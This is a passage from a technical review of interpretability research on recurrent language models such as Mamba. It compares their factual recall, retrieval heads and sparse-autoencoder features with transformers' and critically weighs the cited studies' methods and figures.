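Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to the narrower intervention in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, setting single entries of the unrolled matrix to zero. They blocked routes into the last token in nine consecutive layers at a time, using 672 facts that every compared model had answered correctly. The table summarises their results.

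| Tokens blocked from the last token | Mamba models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large drop in late-middle layers | Large drop in late-middle layers |
| Relation | Matters mainly in later layers | In GPT-2, matters mainly in early layers |
| First token | Little effect | Drop in GPT-2 and nearly all Llama 3 and Mistral models |
| Last token itself | In Mamba-1, a drop, then a sharp rise in the final layers; little dependence in Mamba-2 | Little effect |

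The drop for the subject is good evidence that the recurrence carries information from the subject to the end, since it occurred despite any leakage. The other rows are harder to interpret. In the circuits described earlier, Mamba wrote names to its state one token late. If it does the same with facts, information about a subject enters the state at the first token of the relation, and blocking the relation would also remove some of that information. This might explain some of Mamba's dependence on relation tokens in later layers. Endy and colleagues did not test this possibility, and they say their method cannot explain the convolution.

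The strangest result is in the last row, where blocking the last token's route to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The choice of facts may contribute to this. The model already ranked the right answer first in every case, so any change that made it more confident would raise that answer's probability. Repeating the test on facts the model gets wrong would show whether the intervention improves recall or only confidence.

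Endy and colleagues also blocked only some of the channels between the subject and the last token. They sorted the channels by learned decay rate and compared the slowest-decaying third with the fastest-decaying third. Blocking the slow channels did about as much damage as blocking all of them, while blocking the fast ones did almost none. This is expected from the update equation, because a fast channel has lost most of the information about the subject by the end of the prompt. The result is still useful because it narrows the search for factual information to a third of the channels.

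### Recall in models trained from scratch

A fact about Michael Jordan could reach a model's answer by many routes, and nobody knows in advance which one the model has learned. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem with associative recall, the artificial key-value task described earlier. Their sequences contained 32 randomly matched pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, so a model could find the answer only in the sequence.

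They trained two-layer models of seven architectures and looked for where each one joined a key to its value. They replaced the relevant key with another symbol, which destroyed performance, then restored the original activation at one token between the two layers. If restoring it at the value repairs the answer, the first layer has moved the key to the value, where the second layer can find it. If restoring it at the query (the key's repetition at the end) repairs the answer, the first layer has already retrieved the value. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models.

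| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The Based model alternates layers of short convolution with layers of linear attention, a recurrent approximation of attention. It divides the task between its layers as the attention model does, whereas Mamba and DeltaNet complete the task in the first layer. Single-layer models confirm this difference. With one layer, Mamba answered 96.25% of queries correctly, compared with 91.25% with two, while attention and Based failed.

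Arora and colleagues at first called Mamba's method direct retrieval rather than induction, but an intervention between layers can't detect steps within a layer. When they instead restored the convolution's output, they found two steps. The convolution moved the key, usually to the next key as described earlier, and the recurrence then did the retrieval. They conclude that Mamba also performs induction, in the sense that it associates first and retrieves afterwards, but does both within one layer.

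Models without the convolution, or with one that covered only the current token, failed to learn associative recall. Arora and colleagues suspected that the convolution was needed because each key stands directly before its value, so they designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which the distance between the two varies. A random grammar generates the sequences, and the model has to name the symbol that governs another symbol in the grammar's tree. This resembles working out who ate the chicken in "John had chicken and Mary had pork", where the name and the food need not be neighbours.

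Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task, and it could learn the task without a convolution. At the largest width, Mamba without a convolution scored 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. But its mechanism had changed. Restoring the activation at the value now repaired most of the answer, so Mamba had spread the two steps over two layers, as an attention model does. Even on ordinary associative recall, models with similar scores could use different mechanisms. A Mamba model of width 32 reached 74.4% and one of width 64 reached 79.4%, but the narrower model did the retrieval in its second layer.

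Treecall's grammar makes some pairings more common than others, so a model can partly memorise the answers, a weakness that associative recall avoids. When Arora and colleagues withheld a fifth of the possible query-answer pairs from training, the widest attention model answered 95.62% of familiar pairs correctly and 68.12% of withheld ones.

### Gathering and aggregating in pretrained models

Pretrained recurrent models also have trouble retrieving information from their context. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced part of this difficulty to a few heads. They began with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the model answers with a letter, so it must both know the right answer and find the letter that goes with it.

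The researchers removed layers from the end of each model until its MMLU score collapsed, then kept the smallest version that still did well. For the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, this version scored 66% on MMLU, but its score on tests that depend mainly on knowledge had fallen to 39%. Its last two remaining layers were critical. A gather head in the first of these layers collects each answer option into the last token of its line. An aggregate head in the second then compares these summaries from the end of the prompt and picks out the right one.

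Bick and colleagues then removed every head in these two layers except the few that seemed to matter, and tested the effect of removing those too. They did the same with Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, and with Falcon-Mamba-7B, where a "head" is a single channel. The table gives the MMLU scores, for which guessing would yield 25%.

| Model | Heads kept (gather + aggregate) | Both kinds kept | Without gather heads | Without aggregate heads | Without either |
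|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

In Llama, the gather and aggregate heads are useless without each other, but in the recurrent models, one kind still helps when the other is missing. Either the two steps are less clearly separated in those models or earlier layers perform part of the computation. A further test restricted the heads to their supposed routes, so that gather heads could use only tokens within one option and aggregate heads could use only the summaries. All three models kept their scores. This supports the proposed mechanism for the last two layers, though the test left every earlier layer intact.

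Transformers and recurrent models differ more at full size. Disabling 20 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, lowered its MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, while disabling 30 in Llamba-8B, a recurrent model, lowered its score only from 60.7% to 58.1%. Bick and colleagues infer that recurrent models spread retrieval over many weak heads, but a poor choice of heads could also produce this gradual decline. They ranked heads by removing one at a time and measuring recall of key-value pairs, and the ranking depended on details of the prompt. When the prompt ended with a space, removing a single head had a visible effect only with much longer lists of pairs.

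Their most direct evidence that aggregation is the weak point comes from a replacement experiment. They trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama, then assembled the layers without further training. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then put the original Llama layers back one at a time. Most barely changed the MMLU score or lowered it, but layer 17 raised it to 50%. One attention head from that layer raised it to 44%, and adding a second accounted for the rest of the layer's gain. Two heads therefore accounted for half of the MMLU gap between the models. The share may differ in a recurrent model trained as a whole, because its other layers could adapt to a weak aggregator. Hybrid models seem to solve the problem by leaving aggregation to their attention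 layers.

Bick and colleagues find the same mechanism in transformers and recurrent models, and present this as contradicting Arora and colleagues. They attribute the disagreement to the difference between small models on synthetic tasks and pretrained models on natural ones. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because the later analysis of Mamba's convolution also found two steps. The remaining dispute is whether a recurrent model performs them in one layer or two, which appears to depend on the task and model size.

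Training small models from scratch and studying large pretrained ones provide different evidence. Arora and colleagues trained about 200 models per experiment, so they could remove the convolution before training and test whether a model learns the task without it. Removing it from a finished model would only show that this model relied on it. But a two-layer model has few places where a mechanism can form. Only by studying a large pretrained model can researchers find out whether training on ordinary text produces a handful of strong heads or many weak ones, and whether retrieval limits performance on tests that people care about.

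### First and last items

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, combined the two approaches by giving pretrained models an artificial task. Falcon Mamba 7B read lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then had to complete one of them. It recalled the first and last statements best and the middle ones worst, a pattern that psychologists call primacy and recency in human memory. The primacy effect fits the bias towards the first key that Pitorro and Treviso found in Mamba-2.

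To explain primacy, Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels with long memories. They multiplied the retention factors from the start of a list to its end and selected channels in which more than 70% of the state entries kept at least 70% of their early content. This measure takes account of the step sizes on the actual text as well as the learned decay rates. The selected channels were concentrated in a few layers. Setting the retention factors of the selected channels in three layers to zero at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. The method also worked in Mamba 1.4B, but strong effects required intervening in more layers. The drop in recall was smaller for lists of 32 statements, probably because the model already did poorly on them.

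The intervention identifies channels the model needs to recall the first item, but it doesn't explain why the first item has an advantage. Retention factors lie between 0 and 1, so a channel that keeps 70% of the first item until the end also keeps at least 70% of every later one. It is also uncertain what the intervention removed. A retention factor of zero in the update equation erases the state from before the current token but still lets the current token write to the state.

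A smaller experiment suggests a better explanation, which is that Mamba starts with an empty state, so nothing interferes with the first item when it arrives. When Airlangga and colleagues filled the initial state of layer 31 with random numbers, recall of the middle items improved and the curve flattened. They tested layers one at a time and present layer 31 as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

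Recency is easier to explain because the last items have had the least time to decay. When the researchers inserted random tokens between the list and the question, recall fell at every position, most of all for recent items.

Recall of the middle items was worse when every statement used the same verb. Airlangga and colleagues measured a smaller average step size in sequences that repeated a token every few positions than in random ones, which means slower forgetting and weaker writes. This is evidence against their suggestion that repetition makes Mamba forget faster by changing its step sizes. Weaker writes could still hurt recall of the middle items, but so could interference, because statements that share a verb probably produce more similar keys. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

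## Do recurrent models learn the same features as transformers?

The circuits described so far consist of layers, heads and channels. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find smaller units, called features, which researchers can compare between architectures. For example, if Mamba and a transformer both have a feature for names that have already occurred, what researchers know about it in one model may help them understand the other.

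*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was the first broad test of transformer methods on recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV. It covered three techniques, none of which used SAEs. The researchers steered the models by adding a vector to their activations, and they read intermediate predictions with the tuned lens, which translates a layer's activations into next-token probabilities. They also tried to recover correct answers from the activations of models fine-tuned to give false ones under certain conditions. Most of the techniques worked, and the researchers could improve some of them by using the recurrent state. These results were encouraging, but researchers choose in advance what to look for with each technique, so two models could pass the same tests and still have different features.

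### Where to attach an SAE

Researchers can train an SAE on any activation in a model, and the location determines what they can find. A Mamba block has four main places to train one.

| Location | What a feature there can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a block | What the model has computed about the current token and its context | Which block added the information, and whether it came through a convolution or a state |
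| Output of one block | What that block adds at the current token | Whether the convolution, the state or the gate was responsible |
| Input to the recurrence | What the layer is about to write | How strongly the layer writes it, how long it lasts and whether a later token reads it |
| State | What the layer has retained from the text | Which token wrote it and whether a later token reads it |

In the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), layer 39 of mamba-370m stores a name well before the layer's output affects the answer, so an SAE on the residual stream could miss the stored name until then. An SAE on the input to the recurrence could detect the name as the layer writes it, one token after the name appears in the text.

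The residual stream is the natural place to compare architectures because it has the same role in both, while the other locations have no exact counterpart in a transformer. But this comparison covers what layers have passed on and shows little about how they store it. SAEs can also be attached to the state itself, as Young does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists superposition in recurrent states as a question that research on transformers has not addressed. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

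### Matching features by when they fire

Wang and colleagues, who traced the induction circuit in mamba-130m, compared that model's features with those of the transformer Pythia-160M. The two models suit a comparison because they share a tokenizer, were trained on the same text and both have 768-dimensional residual streams. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after every block, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. Each SAE had 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the stream.

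They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature fired at each token. For every Pythia feature i, they searched all layers of Mamba for the feature whose activations correlated with it most closely:

match(i) = max over j of corr(v_i, v_j)

Here v_i is the list of feature i's activations over the million tokens, and v_j is the corresponding list for feature j in Mamba. If both features fire only on opening brackets, and equally strongly each time, their correlation is 1.

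The average of these highest correlations was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. To find out how much of the remaining difference comes from the architecture, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with two comparisons that kept the architecture the same. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia model trained from another random seed, and 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

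Even when a model is compared with itself, the average correlation is 0.19 below a perfect match. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Individual features vary more than you can tell from these averages. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was about as good as in the second Pythia model. For 90%, the difference between the two correlations was between -0.22 and 0.14.

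The gap of 0.02 may be a slight underestimate. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the second Pythia model, which makes a high correlation by chance more likely. Wang and colleagues also searched from Mamba to Pythia, where there are half as many candidates. Correlations were even higher, which they attribute mainly to Mamba's larger share of simple features. This makes it less likely that the number of candidates explains the result, though it may still have some effect.

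When Wang and colleagues applied the same search to individual neurons instead of SAE features, they found almost no similarity between the neurons in Pythia's feed-forward layers and Mamba's channels after the SiLU function. Picking the best of many candidates therefore doesn't produce high correlations by itself. However, SAE features are sparser than neurons, so a stricter control would be to train SAEs on an untrained Mamba model. Its residual stream also contains the current token, but any matches found there could not come from what the model had learned.

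Matching features also appear at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matches one around layer 6 of Mamba's 24. The correspondence is looser near the input, where Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba uses a larger share of its layers for simple features.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the study with RWKV-169M, an earlier and smaller relative of RWKV-7. The correlations were slightly lower than for Mamba, but the pattern was nearly the same. They can't say whether the difference comes from the model or from how well the SAEs trained, so they don't conclude that RWKV is less like a transformer than Mamba is.

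### Why simple features match best

Feature pairs with a correlation close to 1 typically fire on a single token, such as a bracket, a digit or a common suffix. More complex features mostly have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. When Wang and colleagues inspected Pythia features with correlations below 0.2, most showed no recognisable pattern.

To check this impression, they had the language model GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity based on the ten texts that activated it most. A 1 meant a feature for a single token, and a 4 meant one for a high-level structure, such as return statements in computer code. Simpler features tended to have better matches, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia model.

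A moderate correlation can be hard to interpret. Suppose a feature in each model responds to legal documents, but one is strongest on the names of courts and the other on case numbers. Their correlation might be 0.5 even though a person would give them the same label. Another pair might also have a correlation of 0.5 because one feature responds to legal documents and the other to formal writing in general.

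This limits what a researcher looking for circuits can learn from the average of 0.74. Any language model has to represent the current token, so matches between single-token features are unsurprising. A circuit for IOI also needs features such as "second mention of a name", which depend on context and are more likely to have moderate correlations. The gap of 0.02 between architectures is less affected, because the search started from the same Pythia features in both comparisons.

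### A second comparison and its missing baseline

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reached an even stronger conclusion than Wang and colleagues. They compared one layer from the middle of mamba-130m with one from the middle of Pythia-70m, using 10 million tokens from Wikipedia. They recorded only whether a feature fires on each token, not how strongly. They then compared features by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

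For 12,285 of 12,288 Mamba features, the best match in Pythia scored above 0.35, which Nagaraj and colleagues call strong alignment. They conclude that the two models represent almost the same concepts, at least in the middle layers.

The scores don't support such a strong conclusion. If two features each fire on 1,000 tokens, a similarity of 0.35 means they share about 519 of them. The best match in the study scored 0.412, which would be about 584 shared tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the 0.35 cutoff after looking at the distribution of scores, and they acknowledge that they have no baseline for unrelated features.

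Without a baseline, one can't tell how many matches are due to chance. If two unrelated features each fire on a fraction p of tokens, their expected similarity is p / (2 - p). For features that fire on 1% of tokens this is only 0.005, but for features that fire on half of tokens it is 0.33. Since even the weakest activation counted as firing, frequent firing could explain part of the result. It would also help explain why nearly all the scores fall between 0.35 and 0.412, whereas Wang and colleagues found both near-perfect matches and very poor ones. Comparing random pairs of features would test this explanation.

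Nagaraj and colleagues also examined the few features that matched less well. One Mamba feature fired on times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest match in Pythia fired only on the line break after a time in a table. They suggest that the limited size of Mamba's state forces the model to combine unrelated details in one feature.

A simpler explanation is that the SAEs differed in size. Mamba's dictionary had 12,288 features and Pythia's had 32,768. A smaller dictionary has to cover the same variety of text with fewer features, so its features are more likely to combine unrelated patterns. The larger Pythia dictionary also gave each Mamba feature more possible matches. Nagaraj and colleagues admit both problems and present their explanation as a hypothesis. Their evidence is one pair of features from the residual stream, which is weak evidence about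 the capacity of the state.

### The claim that only 5% of features transfer

In an appendix to a paper mainly about steering, Mohan and colleagues report that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer. This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found a close match for more than 30% of Pythia's features. Mohan and colleagues also report a similarity of 0.78 for activations and 0.23 for function, and infer that features that look alike often encode different information.

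The figure of 5% is difficult to evaluate because Mohan and colleagues don't define "transferable" where they report it. Their SAE, which they describe as a low-rank projection, compresses 768 numbers to 230, whereas SAEs usually expand their input into a large dictionary. Each of its features may therefore combine many of the features that Wang and colleagues compared. Their transformer, GPT-2, was also trained on different text than Mamba, so the difference may not come from the architecture. They give no corresponding figure for two transformers.

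Still, two features can fire on the same tokens without being interchangeable. Suppose a feature in Pythia and one in Mamba both fire on the second mention of a name. In Pythia the feature might lower the probability of repeating that name, while in Mamba it might only help to predict the next verb. Their activations could correlate almost perfectly, but replacing one function with the other would change the model's output. Wang and colleagues measured when features fire, as did Nagaraj and colleagues, but neither group tested what the matched features do.

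Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this distinction in *SharedSAE*. They trained a single dictionary on four transformers with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model had its own encoder, which turns activations into features, and its own decoder, which turns features back into activations. All four models shared the same list of features, so a description written for a feature in one model could also serve for the others.

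Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder to fit the hybrid model Qwen3.5-2B to it. The shared features reconstructed the hybrid's activations 97% as well as an SAE trained specifically for that model. For the median feature, 31 of the 50 tokens on which it fired most strongly in the hybrid were also among its top 50 in the original transformers.

This is good evidence that a dictionary learned from transformers can describe the residual stream of a largely recurrent model, but weaker evidence that the hybrid would have learned the same features independently. During half the training, the transformers' activations determined which features the hybrid's encoder could use, so some of the agreement comes from the method. The hybrid also has attention layers, and Ognev and colleagues used only one layer from each model, at about 85% of its depth.

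The comparison of the four transformers measures shared meaning and shared function separately. Scores for how clearly a description identifies a feature had a correlation above 0.9 between models, while scores for the feature's effect on the output had a correlation of only 0.48. Some shared features steered all four models towards the same concept, but features that detected single tokens never steered any of them.

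The functional tests did not include the hybrid, but they show that matching features can have different effects even when both models are transformers. A functional similarity of 0.23 between Mamba and GPT-2 is therefore not enough to show that recurrence causes the difference.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from mixing these measures. Mohan and colleagues also report high similarity between activations, so their results don't contradict the finding that many features in Mamba and transformers fire on the same tokens. It is still unclear how often those features serve the same function. One could test this by removing a feature from Pythia, removing its match from Mamba, and comparing how the next-token probabilities change. These probabilities are directly comparable because the models share a tokenizer. Repeating the experiment with a second Pythia model would show how much of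 any difference is due to the architecture.

### Features that change with the seed

All of these comparisons assume that an SAE finds the features a model has. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs on the same feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order. Only the random seed that set their starting weights differed.

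An SAE has one vector that detects each feature and another that adds the feature back during reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by how similar their detecting vectors were and once by their reconstructing vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

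Comparing more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so they were not just noise. For instance, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

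TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which discourages activity without fixing the number of active features. This held even when both types were equally sparse. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of features recurred in smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2 with an L1 penalty.

Wang and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which may help explain why retraining their SAEs still gave an average correlation of 0.81. They also compared when features fire instead of the directions of their vectors, and allowed a feature's match to come from any layer. The two results are compatible, but they show that a percentage of shared features means little without the corresponding figure for two SAEs on the same model, since even a perfect copy of Pythia would have scored only 42% on Paulo and Belrose's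 test.

This instability affects circuits whose nodes are SAE features. If a circuit has ten features and each has a 42% chance of reappearing, a second SAE would contain about four of them on average. The number could be higher, since features that fire often tend to be more stable. One SAE might have a single feature for repeated names, while another has separate features for first names and surnames. Circuits built from either SAE could be faithful even though their diagrams look different.

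A high faithfulness score is therefore evidence that a set of features is sufficient for a task, but not that the model's computation divides into exactly those units. Similar reconstruction quality doesn't establish this either. Ognev and colleagues trained their shared dictionary three times, and the share of variance it explained differed by no more than 0.003 between runs, but SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different features.

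Researchers can reduce the risk by training several SAEs, rebuilding the circuit with each and keeping the conclusions that recur. In the IOI task, these might include the layer where information about the repeated name first appears, the tokens that carry it and the effect of removing it. This check is especially important for recurrent models because Paulo and Belrose tested only transformers and Wang and colleagues retrained SAEs only on Pythia. Young's SAEs for the recurrent state also use TopK, the type that was less stable in transformers.

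## Building circuits out of sparse features

Indirect object identification (IOI) depends on layer 39 of mamba-370m, but ablating the whole layer doesn't show which of its activations the task uses or what they represent. A circuit made of sparse features could show both. For example, one node might be a feature for "Lucas" at the word after the name, and another might be a feature for repeated names. Edges would show how these features affect the answer at the last token.

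Researchers have built such circuits for transformers in two ways. One is to describe a model's activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and estimate the edges between features from gradients. The other is to replace some layers with transcoders, which makes it possible to calculate the edges exactly if certain other quantities stay fixed.

### The sparse feature circuit algorithm

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed the SAE approach and tested it on subject-verb agreement in the small transformer Pythia-70m. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The changed prompt has "athletes" instead of "athlete", and the score compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. The algorithm has five steps:

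1. Decompose the activations. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer's attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream. An SAE writes an activation x as x = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + ... + b + ε. Here f_i is the strength of feature i, v_i is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the error, meaning whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Each feature and each error becomes a node, with a separate copy at every token.
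2. Estimate the effect of each node. This is the change in the score when the node takes its value from the changed prompt, estimated with integrated gradients at ten points.
3. Keep every node whose average effect exceeds a threshold, whether the effect is positive or negative.
4. Estimate the edges between the remaining nodes and apply a second threshold. An edge's effect is the change in the earlier node, times the response of the later node, times the response of the score to the later node. If these are -0.8, 0.5 and 2, the effect is -0.8.
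5. Set all other nodes to their average values at the same token position and calculate the circuit's faithfulness on held-out prompts.

The error nodes make the unpruned graph reproduce the model exactly. They also let researchers measure how much of a circuit's performance depends on activations that the features don't describe.

Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance across four types of sentence, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The feature circuits also did well on completeness, since ablating a few of their nodes destroyed the full model's performance. These scores apply from layer 2 onwards. Marks and colleagues left the first two layers intact because early features often respond to particular words, which may not appear in the held-out sentences.

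The SAEs left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely reduced performance, while removing those for attention and feed-forward outputs reduced it less. A circuit can therefore be faithful partly because it includes vectors that nobody has interpreted.

Circuits that are small enough to read may explain much less. For the sentence about the athlete and the managers, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. Faithfulness was then 0.21, which means the circuit accounted for only about a fifth of the performance. Its two paths are plausible. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. In the other, features detect the start of the clause about the managers and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause.

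A second experiment provides better evidence that the features are useful units, because removing some of them changed a classifier's behaviour in the way their interpretations implied. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. The circuit behind its decisions contained 67 features, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's output had matched gender 87.4% of the time, and this fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

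Feature circuits can also reveal several mechanisms behind a single behaviour. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped texts on which Pythia-70m made similar predictions. In one group, the task was to predict the next number in a sequence. The circuit for this group contained general features for counting upwards as well as narrow induction features for patterns such as "A3 ... A". In a graph of whole layers, both mechanisms could appear as the same edge.

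### The same algorithm in Mamba

The residual stream after each block is the easiest place to find nodes in Mamba. Wang and colleagues had SAEs there for mamba-130m, but they traced its induction circuit by patching components. If these are the only nodes, an edge across a block combines the effects of the convolution, the state and the gate. Separating them requires additional SAEs on the input and output of the recurrence.

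With SAEs in all three places, the route of "Lucas" through layer 39 might look like this:

- The convolution connects a feature in the residual stream at "Lucas" to a feature in the recurrence's input at "and", one token later.
- The state connects that feature to one in the recurrence's output at the last token.
- The gate and output projection connect the output feature to one in the residual stream that promotes "Lucas" as the answer.

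Edges through the convolution reach only the next few tokens, while edges through the state can reach any later token. In one channel, the strength of a state edge is the feature's contribution to the input multiplied by the weight from the unrolled recurrence.

A feature can also affect the output by changing the selection parameters. Suppose a feature for the end of a sentence increases the step size at a full stop. This may erase part of what the state holds about "Lucas" without writing anything new about him. Ordinary gradients include this effect, so the graph would show an edge from the full stop to the answer that looks just like an edge that carries a name.

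Calculating each edge twice, first letting the selection parameters respond to the feature and then holding them fixed, would separate these effects. For the second token in the earlier three-token example, the results would be 0.16 and 0.8. A large difference between the two results means that the edge mainly controls memory, while a small difference means that it mainly carries content.

Adding up the effects at all tokens would hide this structure. Marks and colleagues do so for texts that don't follow a template, because a given position has no fixed meaning across them. In Mamba, the sum would combine effects at a name's own position with effects at the next token, where the write occurs. It would be safer to keep token positions separate, or to align the texts at the name before averaging.

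Error nodes also need more attention in a recurrent model. If an SAE on the recurrence's input always misses the same component, such as a weak signal that marks the current topic, the error builds up in the state, just as a constant shift from mean ablation does. An SAE that explains 95% of the variance at single tokens may therefore explain much less of what the model reads from the state at a later token. A Mamba circuit should be scored with and without its error nodes, separately for each of the three locations.

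Step 5 of the algorithm has a related problem because setting a feature in the recurrence's input to its average also changes the step size, which can alter how long the state retains other features. A drop in performance might therefore come from losing the ablated feature or from forgetting other features faster. Repeating the ablation with the selection parameters held at their original values would help distinguish the two.

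The calculations take a lot of compute but are feasible for small models. If 50 features are active at each of three locations in 48 blocks, a prompt of 20 tokens has 144,000 active features. Integrated gradients require separate runs for nodes that depend on each other, so the 144 successive locations, with ten points each, take 1,440 gradient calculations per batch of prompts.

Edges are an even bigger problem, since two dictionaries of 32,768 features allow about a billion connections at a single token. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids testing each connection by predicting later activations from earlier ones with a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. On InterpBench's transformers, whose circuits are known, this was about as accurate as edge attribution patching and much faster. However, because the regression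 uses recorded activations, it may link features that only share a common cause. For Mamba, it would also have to include features from earlier tokens. The method would be most useful for choosing which edges to test by intervention.

### Scaling a bottleneck in Mamba

Mohan and colleagues also combined SAEs, attribution and ablation in Mamba, but in a different way. They trained an SAE on mamba-130m to summarise its activations, then looked for a layer that limits the model's performance. The SAE was a reason for this search, but they did not use it to choose which activations to change later.

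Stochastic parameter decomposition led Mohan and colleagues to layer 20. This method splits a model's weights into many parts, only a few of which should matter for any one input. The entropy of the parts' importance spiked to 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.02 in layer 19 and 0.92 in layer 21. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the layer forces varied information through a narrow set of parameters. But higher entropy means that importance is less concentrated. They also report that layer 20 used more dimensions than its neighbours, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

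In layer 20, they used the unrolled attention-like matrix to weight the tokens and combined the layer's activations into 768 values. They call these values subspaces, although each appears to be a single coordinate. Of the 668 they selected, 435 each lowered next-token accuracy by more than 2% when set to zero, so they multiplied those by 5. They multiplied another 155, which had little effect on accuracy, by 2.

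The main evidence for a bottleneck is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence after ablation, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change. It was 813 for layer 20 and 1.0 for each neighbouring layer. The 813 is difficult to interpret because an average divergence that large per token would require far more extreme probabilities than language models normally produce. The values may have been rescaled, since both neighbours are at exactly 1.0. Mohan and colleagues also report 813 for ablating only the bias that sets the step size in layer 20.

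Their other ablations suggest the opposite. The table shows next-token accuracy after removing each layer, and accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test, after scaling each layer's activations.

| Layer | Accuracy with the layer removed (intact model: 63.5%) | IFEval accuracy with the layer scaled (unscaled model: 72.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 56.5% | 65.0% |
| 19 | 33.0% | 69.0% |
| 20 | 77.0% | 72.5% |
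| 21 | 32.0% | 59.0% |
| 22 | 8.0% | 61.0% |

Removing layer 20 improved the model, and removing just the selected subspaces raised accuracy further, to 78.0%. Mohan and colleagues argue that the layer amplifies some information too much and suppresses alternatives, so either removing or amplifying the subspaces can help. This is possible, but the hypothesis is hard to test because improvements from opposite interventions both count as support. It also doesn't explain why removing hundreds of subspaces one at a time hurt the model while removing them together helped.

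The study's main result is an average gain of 8.27% from scaling. The conference abstract reports this average for five state-space models, but the full paper reports the same average for seven. For the original Mamba model, the full paper lists an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement of 17.5%, on IFEval, which is impossible unless the two figures use different units. The table above also shows no improvement on IFEval from scaling layer 20.

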